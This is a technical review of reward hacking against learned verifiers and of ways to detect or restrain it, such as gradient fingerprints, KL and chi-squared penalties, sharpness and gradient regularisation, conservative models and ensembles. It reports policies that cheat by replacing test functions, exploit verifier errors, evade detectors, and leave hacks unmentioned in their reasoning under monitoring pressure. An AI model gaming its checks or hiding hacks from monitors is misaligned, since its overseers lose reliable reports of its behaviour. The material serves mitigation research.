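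Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one on the ordinary check and one on the check with renamed trains. In the first run, the rewards from the two checks agreed until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

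That second result shows only that the model did not learn to use names. A model could also describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". This list would still pass after the renaming, so comparing the two checks would not reveal it. An invariance test detects only exploits that depend on the feature it changes.

A slightly different form of the method applies to learned verifiers. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, reworded a trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. For the robot arm, the engineers could rotate the arm, the bin and the table together. The rotation does not affect whether the arm hits anything, so if it lowers the verifier's score from 0.97 to 0.30, at least one of the two scores is badly wrong. The engineers would still need the true check to find out which.

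### Fingerprints from the policy's own gradients

A policy's written reasoning may look sound even when its answer came from a shortcut. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, looked for signs in the model's internal computation instead. They asked which small change to the model's parameters would make a given response more likely. Their assumption is that these changes point in different directions for shortcuts and for real solutions. (This gradient passes through the policy and has nothing to do with the slope of the verifier.)

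The method selects the five layers of the network that change the model's internal representation most and attaches a small set of extra parameters to each. For each response, it computes the gradient of the response's probability with respect to these parameters. It then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection and rescales the result to length 1 to produce the response's *fingerprint*. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and a reviewer reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group to decide which group consists of hacks. In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model.

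Every response then gets a score based on its squared distances d_H and d_N to the centres of the hacking and non-hacking groups:

exp(−d_H) / (exp(−d_H) + exp(−d_N))

A response with distances of 0.5 and 1.0, for example, gets a score of 0.62, so it probably belongs to the hacking group.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In mathematics and coding, they hid the correct answer in the prompt, for example as the problem's ID number. They counted a correct response as a hack if the model failed when the hidden answer was wrong. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

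The comparison used F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. On logic, fingerprints scored about 0.8. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 0.6, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4. On coding, the three methods scored about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. In mathematics, fingerprints detected hacks from the earliest versions tested, when the other two methods scored at most 0.53 and 0.43.

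An F1 of 0.8 is less impressive when hacks are common. A detector that flags every response scores 0.67 if half of the responses are hacks, and 0.88 if 78% are, as in the logic task by step 30. The comparison with the other detectors is fairer, although those had no reviewer to inspect examples.

The method also became less accurate in mathematics once more than 90% of responses were hacks. The clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size, so it starts to divide the hacks between groups. Very rare hacks would probably cause the same problem, but Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly when hacks were present but not yet dominant. Audits easily detect common hacks. If hacks make up 90% of accepted outputs, checking two of those outputs will find at least one hack 99% of the time.

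It is unclear whether fingerprints would detect exploitation of a learned safety check's errors. Looking up a leaked answer is a different computation from solving a problem, but the arm's policy may use the same computation to produce a motion that clears the bin by a centimetre and one that clips it. If so, there would be no reason to expect their fingerprints to differ.

Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacks became dominant, sampled new responses, and kept those that had correct answers and didn't look like hacks. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses. The table shows true accuracy in percent.

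| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the fingerprint selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without leaked answers | 48.4 | 36.5 | n/a |

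Fingerprints did best of the three selections on every task, though their lead over TRACE was only about nine problems in mathematics and seven in logic. The experiment applied the detector once, to responses the model had already produced, so the model could not adapt to it.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Penalising whatever a detector flags makes the detector part of the proxy reward. The policy then trains on a combination of the verifier and the detector, and it can raise its score by producing errors that neither catches.

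*Steering RL Training* tested how well such penalties work. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen, solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Detecting this kind of tampering is similar to detecting outputs that a learned verifier misreads. Without countermeasures, the policy learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and afterwards cheated on 79% of test problems.

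The researchers compared two uses of a detector. A *penalty* cancelled the reward for a correct solution whenever the detector flagged the response. *Screening* removed flagged responses from the update. They ran each combination of method and detector three times.

With a perfect detector, penalties and screening both almost eliminated cheating, and the policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect detectors, penalties were more reliable. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the screening runs but in one of the penalty runs. A language model judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection when used for penalties, but when it was used for screening, the policy learned to cheat in two of three runs.

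Screening can fail even when the detector catches most cheats. Suppose the policy gives 16 responses to a problem, of which 10 cheat, 1 is correct and 5 are wrong, and the detector catches 9 of the 10 cheats. Screening removes those 9, leaving 7 responses with an average reward of 2/7, or about 0.29. The remaining cheat gets a reward of 1, well above average, so training reinforces it as strongly as the correct solution. With the penalty, all 16 responses stay in the update and the caught cheats get 0, so the average reward is 2/16, or 0.125. The 10 cheats average 0.1, which is below the overall average, so on balance training discourages cheating.

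The penalty only narrowly discourages cheating in this example. If the detector had caught 8 of the 10 cheats, they would have averaged a reward of 0.2 against an overall average of 0.19, and training would have favoured cheating despite the penalty. The result depends on the share of cheats that the detector catches, and the inaccurate judge caught about 85–95% of them. Its false alarms penalised good solutions, so the policies learned less programming.

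Some policies may also have learned to avoid detection. In runs where cheating became common, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. This is weak evidence, because accuracy can fall even if the policy never adapts. For example, a detector that is right on 95% of ordinary responses and 70% of cheats is 94% accurate when 5% of responses are cheats, but only 71% accurate when 95% are. A more suggestive sign is that the judge was worse at reading long responses, and in one run the responses grew unusually long and cheats went undetected. Training against detectors of internal states can also teach a policy to evade them.

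Training pressure on a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the language model of that name, estimates the effect of such pressure from a small existing training run. In the results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

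If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. This was one small run that did not lead to a production model. But in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the decline.

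Keeping a detector out of the reward reduces this pressure but may not remove it. If the engineers save 20 versions of a policy and deploy the one that the held-out panel scores highest, they are selecting partly for the panel's errors. This has a much weaker effect than thousands of updates, but the panel's score for the chosen version will still tend to be too high. Fresh audits of that version do not have this bias, because the engineers did not use them to choose it.

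## Does it help to restrain the policy?

Engineers who cannot improve a verifier can still limit how a policy optimises it. They can keep the policy close to a reference policy, stop training early, steer training away from sharp peaks in the score, or restrict which updates the policy makes. All of these also hold back real improvement, so a restraint is useful only if it blocks errors that the verifier accepts more than it blocks improvement.

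### The KL penalty

The most common restraint is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

E[V(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy (usually the policy before this training began) and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the policy's own outputs, so an output is expensive if the reference policy rarely produces it.

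Suppose the arm's ordinary motions all score 0.8, and one motion in a million is an error that the verifier accepts and scores 1. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximises this objective makes the error about 7 times (e²) as common, still only about seven in a million. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 485 million (e²⁰), and the policy produces almost nothing else. If scores are bounded, a strong enough penalty keeps rare errors rare. But it suppresses rare good motions just as much, because the penalty depends only on how often the reference policy produces a motion.

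### Errors with heavy tails

If scores have no upper limit, even a very strong penalty can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for scores that have a *heavy tail* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any gain in the average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves that gain while staying within that divergence of the reference policy.

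The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original total probability of those outputs. If the score distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

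For example, suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by 10 if it produces outputs that score above 1,000 about 0.67% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.1. Getting the same gain from outputs that score above a million requires a divergence of only about 0.0002. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, which is not a heavy tail, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

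Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the policy in the proof is nearly identical to the reference policy. If the true reward is bounded, the policy gains proxy reward without becoming much better or worse by the true reward. For a safety check, though, even a small share of bad outputs may matter. If the 0.67% were collisions, the arm would have about seven more collisions per thousand motions.

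With light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty instead raises the true reward without limit. Independence is essential here. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier is exact except on outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero, but almost all of the very highest scores go to these mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings the average true reward to 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs with a true reward near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score, so they dominate.)

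Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search guided by the reward model's gradient found a text that scored about 1.9 above average, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model and an average score about 0.02 higher.

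Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, as in the example with mediocre outputs. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

A verifier that returns a probability, like the arm's, cannot produce heavy-tailed scores, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the engineers train on the network's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, that bound disappears. Bounding the score loses nothing when the true check returns only yes or no. It would be a mistake for a trading agent, because the agent would then ignore the difference between large losses and ruinous ones.

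### Fewer hacks or later hacks?

After a fixed training time, a policy trained with a KL penalty may produce better outputs only because it has raised the reward less. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compares image generators trained with and without the penalty. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, but at comparable rewards, both kinds of run produced images with similar faults. The paper concludes that the penalty mainly delays hacking. This conclusion is based on how the images looked, without a measurement of how often the faults occurred.

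Results for language models suggest that the penalty can do more than delay hacking. If delay were its only effect, runs with and without it should be equally good at their best points. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, stopped each run early according to how often a stronger model preferred its answers, and compared the results on test prompts. With 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 44.2% without a penalty and 52.8% with one. With 0.5 billion, it was 12.8% without and 16.9% with. However, they searched for the best penalty strength, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well.

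Early stopping is the simplest restraint to apply, but it depends on knowing when the true reward peaks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. Accuracy on problems without the loophole peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Stopping at the peak would have kept a policy that solved about half of the problems without the loophole, but the proxy reward did not show when that peak occurred.

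For the arm, finding the peak means auditing each saved version of the policy. Detecting a fall in the share of safe motions from 80% to 75%, at two standard errors, takes about 560 true checks per version. Auditing 20 versions would take one computer 39 days, or a hundred computers about nine hours. Early stopping can also only select from the versions that training produces, so it cannot help if the policy starts to exploit the verifier before it has learned much.

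### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A penalty on individual actions can overlook small changes that add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

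They also define reward hacking relative to the reference policy. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive much as people do. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a highway's on-ramps, which sped up the main road but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

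This definition is narrower than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the arm's true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then falls to 0.60 while the proxy keeps rising. The fall counts as hacking under their definition, but not under this one if the reference policy scored 0.50. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned reward.

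Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change in occupancy with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which averages the ratio of new to old visit frequency over the new policy's visits, then subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows much more slowly. If a situation's frequency rises from one visit in a million to one in ten, the increase adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to χ².

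The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the reference policy to a new one can change the average of any such standardised quantity by at most √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² of the gain in proxy reward, so

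true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. With the same r and proxy gain but χ² = 9, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.375. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This threshold is 60% when r = 0.8 and 95% when r = 0.3, so a weak proxy rarely yields a useful guarantee. The bound also holds only if the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

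Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimise for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example with χ² = 4, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to about 0.41. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so the newer one does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies. Training with it can still produce a different policy, and Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than with the earlier method in five environments.

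Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives median true rewards over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
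| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, nearly all of the further benefit came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy was still much closer to the reference policy than to one trained on the true reward. For a language model that gives a single response, penalties on occupancy and on actions are the same. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

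These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. The method also needs another learned network, which estimates the divergence by distinguishing the new policy's visits from the reference policy's.

Sometimes no penalty strength works. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 10, a good policy has 15 at a distance of 4 from the reference policy, and a hacking policy has 40 at a distance of 5. The penalty per unit of distance must be below 1.25 for the good policy to outscore the reference policy, and above 25 for it to outscore the hacking policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable strength in four small grid tasks, using four combinations of policy type and divergence. In one task they found none in any of ten runs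 with any combination. In the most favourable task, a workable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs.

That test compared three fixed policies and did not train new ones with the penalty, so it could have missed a good compromise between them. Its reference policies had also been trained only briefly. The tomato task, one of the four, rarely had a workable penalty strength, although Laidlaw and colleagues had improved on their own reference policy in a similar task. A distance penalty is evidently more useful when the reference policy is already close to the desired behaviour.

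### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Other methods let the policy move far from its starting point but discourage high scores that vanish under a small change. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* measures the sharpness of a verifier V as the average of

V(x) − min V(x + ε)

where the minimum is over all changes ε to the image that are smaller than a set size ρ. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

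In each training update, the generator first produces an image. The method then computes two small changes that each lower the image's score, one to the image and one to the generator's parameters. It generates a new image with the altered parameters, adds the image change, and scores the result. Finally, it updates the original parameters to raise this worst-case score, treating both changes as fixed. The verifier needs no retraining, but it has to be differentiable.

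Suppose an accepted error scores 0.99 but its score falls by 40 per unit of distance, while a good image scores 0.90 and its score falls by only 2 per unit. Within a distance of ρ = 0.01, their worst-case scores are 0.59 and 0.88, so training now favours the good image. If the error's score also fell by 2 per unit, its worst-case score would be 0.97 and training would still favour the error.

To test whether sharpness is related to hacking, the researchers trained a generator on HPSv2 and tracked its sharpness and its scores on PickScore and ImageReward, two other preference scorers. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the measurements come from successive stages of training. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

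The next table shows scores on the HPD prompt set before and after adding the method to three existing pathwise methods. HPSv2.1 belongs to the same family as the training reward.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
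| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore below the original generator's, a possible sign of hacking. Adding the sharpness method raised both. But the sharpness method also raised the training score in all three cases, and for AlignProp it did so by far more than the original training had, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation rather than less hacking at a given score. The researchers also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they describe as supporting evidence only.

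### Gradient regularisation for language models

Ackermann and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, where gradients cannot pass through the verifier to the policy. They subtract a penalty proportional to ‖∇J‖², where J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. They estimate the penalty's effect by comparing the gradient before and after moving the parameters slightly along it. This adds little time, because generating text takes far longer than updating the policy.

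Their theory has two parts. They first show that a flat peak in the policy's parameters makes it unlikely that two similar outputs receive very different scores. This assumes that the policy adds normally distributed noise to a mean output and that the proxy reward is smooth. They then assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs. If two outputs are within a distance δ but their scores differ by more than K, where K exceeds Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. The reward model's loss on pairs of outputs then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

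2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one output. With L = 1, δ = 0.1, K = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025.

The theorem shows that sharp differences imply error, but flat scores can also be inaccurate. For example, a verifier that gives every output the same high score is perfectly flat and useless. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat but incorrect peaks, although they did not observe this.

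The assumption about the true reward also fails for yes-or-no checks. When the arm's elbow clears the rim of the bin, the true verdict jumps from no to yes, so an accurate verifier's output must change sharply there. Training for flatness would push the arm to clear the rim by a wider margin. That may be good for safety, but it would rule out good motions in a tight space.

Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in the main comparisons. The first two results columns below give win rates on instructions, and the last two give accuracy on school mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. All figures are percentages.

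| Training | Instructions, 1.5 billion | Instructions, 3 billion | Mathematics, 0.5 billion | Mathematics, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the mathematics policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In the smaller model, the gradient grew as this hacking began, which fits the idea that training was climbing a sharp peak.

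### Exploits on wide peaks

Flatness helps only if accepted errors lie on sharper peaks than good outputs, and some do not. Tiwari and colleagues' map of the smallest process reward model in their study suggests that its high-scoring token strings occupy a wide peak. They also found that adding a single vector, not restricted to real tokens, raised the average score of a batch of flawed solutions. But they changed the verifier's input tokens, while the other two studies changed an image or a policy's parameters, so the widths are not comparable. They also mapped only the model that was easiest to fool.

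The arm's-reach example has a wide exploit by construction, because the verifier accepts every reach beyond 2.98. At a reach of 4, moving 0.01 towards safety lowers the estimated margin only from 10.6 to about 10.4. No small perturbation would reveal that the true margin is −15.

A policy can also reach a flat region by fully exploiting the verifier. Once the policy trained on the Qwen process reward model had settled on a single empty answer, every answer scored the same, so the gradient was almost zero. A small gradient therefore does not show that the policy is safe, though a large one may be a warning sign while the policy is still learning the exploit.

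In the loophole experiment by Deng and colleagues, flatness delayed the hack but did not prevent it. After one pass through the data, accuracy without the loophole was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with gradient regularisation, and 0.44 with another method that favours flat regions. After two passes, it was zero for all three. A stronger penalty might have delayed the hack for longer.

### Updating only in trusted directions

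Deng and colleagues propose restricting the direction of each update instead. They noticed that the main direction of change in a model's parameters stays fairly stable during training when the model isn't hacking. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity of these directions was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to hack.

The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the resulting change in each weight matrix into directions ordered by size, and keeps the largest one, five or ten. During reinforcement learning, it discards any part of the gradient outside these directions and gives more weight to the larger directions. For instance, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the only direction kept is the first coordinate, the update uses (3, 0).

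| Training | Peak accuracy | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

This is a large difference, but the table may stop just before the hacking starts. The batch sizes imply that two passes took about 190 steps, and Deng and colleagues report that the runs with five and ten directions showed no hacking until about step 200. In the run with one direction, the proxy reward never reached the level of the hacked runs during all 400 steps.

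Discarding most of the gradient can also slow training, which would delay hacking regardless of which directions remained. A comparison with random directions or a lower learning rate would test this, but the paper includes neither. The method also needs correct solutions to problems without the loophole. For the arm, these might be motions that have passed the true check. But if the parameter changes that teach the arm to clear the bin also teach it to clip the rim, restricting the direction would not separate the two behaviors.

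### Screening what the policy learns from

Opryshko and colleagues' method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), screens each new experience (a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation) before the policy can learn from it. MCVL trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both resulting policies and estimates their returns with a learned evaluator, which stays fixed during the comparison. If including the experience lowers the estimate, MCVL discards it.

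In one test, an agent should push a box upwards. A faulty cell pays a bonus of 5 whenever the agent steps on it, so an ordinary learner returns to the cell repeatedly and moves the box down. MCVL's evaluator has learned from experience without the bonus, so it gives a lower estimate to the policy that chases the bonus.

If the evaluator estimates each policy's true return to within ε, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This limit applies to a single decision, so losses could still accumulate over thousands of decisions. The error ε can also be large even if the evaluator predicts individual rewards well. With an error of 0.01 per step, a 100-step simulation and a discount factor of 0.99, these errors alone can add up to 0.63, which makes the limit about 1.3.

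Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, while the ordinary learners hacked the reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Much of the benefit may come from the clean data, because a simpler version without screening, which used a fixed reward model fitted to those data, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But it led to reward hacking in one of the other two, so the screening mattered there.

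MCVL needs a starting set of experiences that contains no hacking. Opryshko and colleagues collected it for the grid tasks in versions without the loophole. For the robot tasks, random actions were enough because they almost never triggered the faulty bonuses. In the box task, 300 steps of training on clean data prevented hacking in every run, while MCVL without it hacked like the ordinary learner. The tomato task also required a simulation that showed which plants were really wet, because the exploit made every plant look watered.

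Most of these exploits give a sudden bonus that the evaluator does not predict, and MCVL usually runs its comparison only when the observed and predicted rewards differ. A learned verifier's errors may be less obvious. If the arm's engineers fitted the evaluator to the verifier's scores, the evaluator might give an unsafe motion the same wrong score as the verifier, and MCVL would let the policy learn from that motion without a check.

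## Does it help to improve the verifier?

Improving the verifier helps most when engineers run the true check on outputs from the current policy. Without new true checks, they can still make the verifier more cautious about unfamiliar outputs, but this lowers the scores of good outputs as well as bad ones. The remedies therefore differ mainly in how many extra true checks they need, which matters a lot if each check takes five minutes.

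### Lowering the scores that a search reaches

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents one remedy that uses only existing data. It was developed for design problems, where researchers have a fixed set of designs with measured results and want a better design. The usual approach is to fit a network f to the measurements, then start from a good design and modify it by gradient ascent on f. The search often ends at a design whose performance f overestimates.

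To train a *conservative objective model*, Trabucco and colleagues run this search during training. From designs in the data, they take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. They then lower the network's scores at the end points and raise its scores on the data, while still fitting the measurements. The loss is

½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_search[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

where y is the measured value of design x, E_search is the average over the end points of the search, and α sets the amount of caution. Without the last term, the network would tend to underestimate ordinary designs too.

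If the network could set every score independently, the best score for a design in the data would be

f(x) = y − α(s/d − 1)

where s is the design's share of the end points and d is its share of the data. With α = 0.1, a design that is five times as common among the end points as in the data loses 0.4, and a design that the search never reaches gains 0.1. In a safety check, that gain could lift a slightly unsafe motion over the threshold. It never exceeds α in this idealised case, so the engineers could raise the threshold by α to compensate. In practice, Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically. It rises when the end points score more than a set amount above the data.

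The final search should take as many steps as the searches in training. If each step moves a design by 0.1, a 50-step search in training reaches at most 5 units from the data. A final search of 100 steps could get 10 units away, where training has not directly lowered any scores and the network may be as wrong as before. Stopping the final search after 25 steps is less risky, but the loss directly lowers scores only at the end points of the training searches. Scores along the way fall only because a network's scores at nearby points tend to move together.

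Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average score at the end points is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true value changes at a limited rate and uses an idealised model of how networks learn. The bound holds only on average, so the network can still overrate individual designs. In their experiments, the exact number of steps mattered less than the theory suggests. Conservative networks gave stable results over a range of search lengths, while searches on an ordinary network found good designs and then moved on to worse ones.

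Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives the median design's true value (higher is better) on the four tasks with continuous designs. In the fourth column, the search used the lowest score from several networks.

| Task | Best design in the data | One ordinary network | Lowest of several networks | Conservative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
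| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |

For the two robot bodies, the cautious network prevented most or all of the collapse. For the hopping robot, it quadrupled the median value, but the data already contained a far better controller. For superconductors, the ordinary network worked well, and the cautious one reduced the true value by about a fifth. This loss is hard to avoid because the method lowers a design's score when the search reaches it, whether or not the design is bad.

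The paper's main results are more favourable because they count only the best of the 128 designs. By that measure, the conservative network improved on the data in all seven tasks. But finding the best design requires running the true check on all 128. The median better represents a policy whose outputs nobody checks individually.

### Several verifiers instead of one

Engineers can also use an *ensemble* of verifiers and trust a score less when the verifiers disagree, as Guo and colleagues did with cost critics. Coste and colleagues tried this with reward models for language in 2023, as did Eisenstein and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), this early work found that ensembles could slow reward hacking but not prevent it.

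The limit comes from errors that the members share. Suppose each verifier's error has variance 1 and any two verifiers' errors have correlation r. The average of K verifiers then has an error variance of

r + (1 − r)/K

Suppose each verifier's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two verifiers have correlation r. With r = 0.5, the error in the average score has variance 0.6 for five verifiers and still about 0.5 for a thousand. Penalising disagreement does not solve the problem, because verifiers that share an error can agree closely. With r = 0.9 and five verifiers, the scores for an output typically have a standard deviation of about 0.32, while the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.96.

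Taking the lowest of several networks' scores helped more with D'Kitty robot bodies than with Ant bodies. It raised the median D'Kitty body from 0.509 to 0.746, but the median Ant body only from 0.134 to 0.185, apparently because the networks overrated many of the same Ant bodies.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary outputs. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preferences and used a larger model's scores as a proxy for true quality. Among a language model's ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among responses that they had optimised to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70. Penalising all disagreement would therefore add noise to the reward for ordinary responses, but extreme disagreement is a useful warning of low quality.

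*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators with a KL penalty on only the images whose training reward is most uncertain. To measure an image's uncertainty, He and colleagues take the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward and subtract its average share on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.60. If it beats 90% and 80% on the others, its uncertainty is 0.10. They report that penalizing the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch, is enough to prevent reward hacking.

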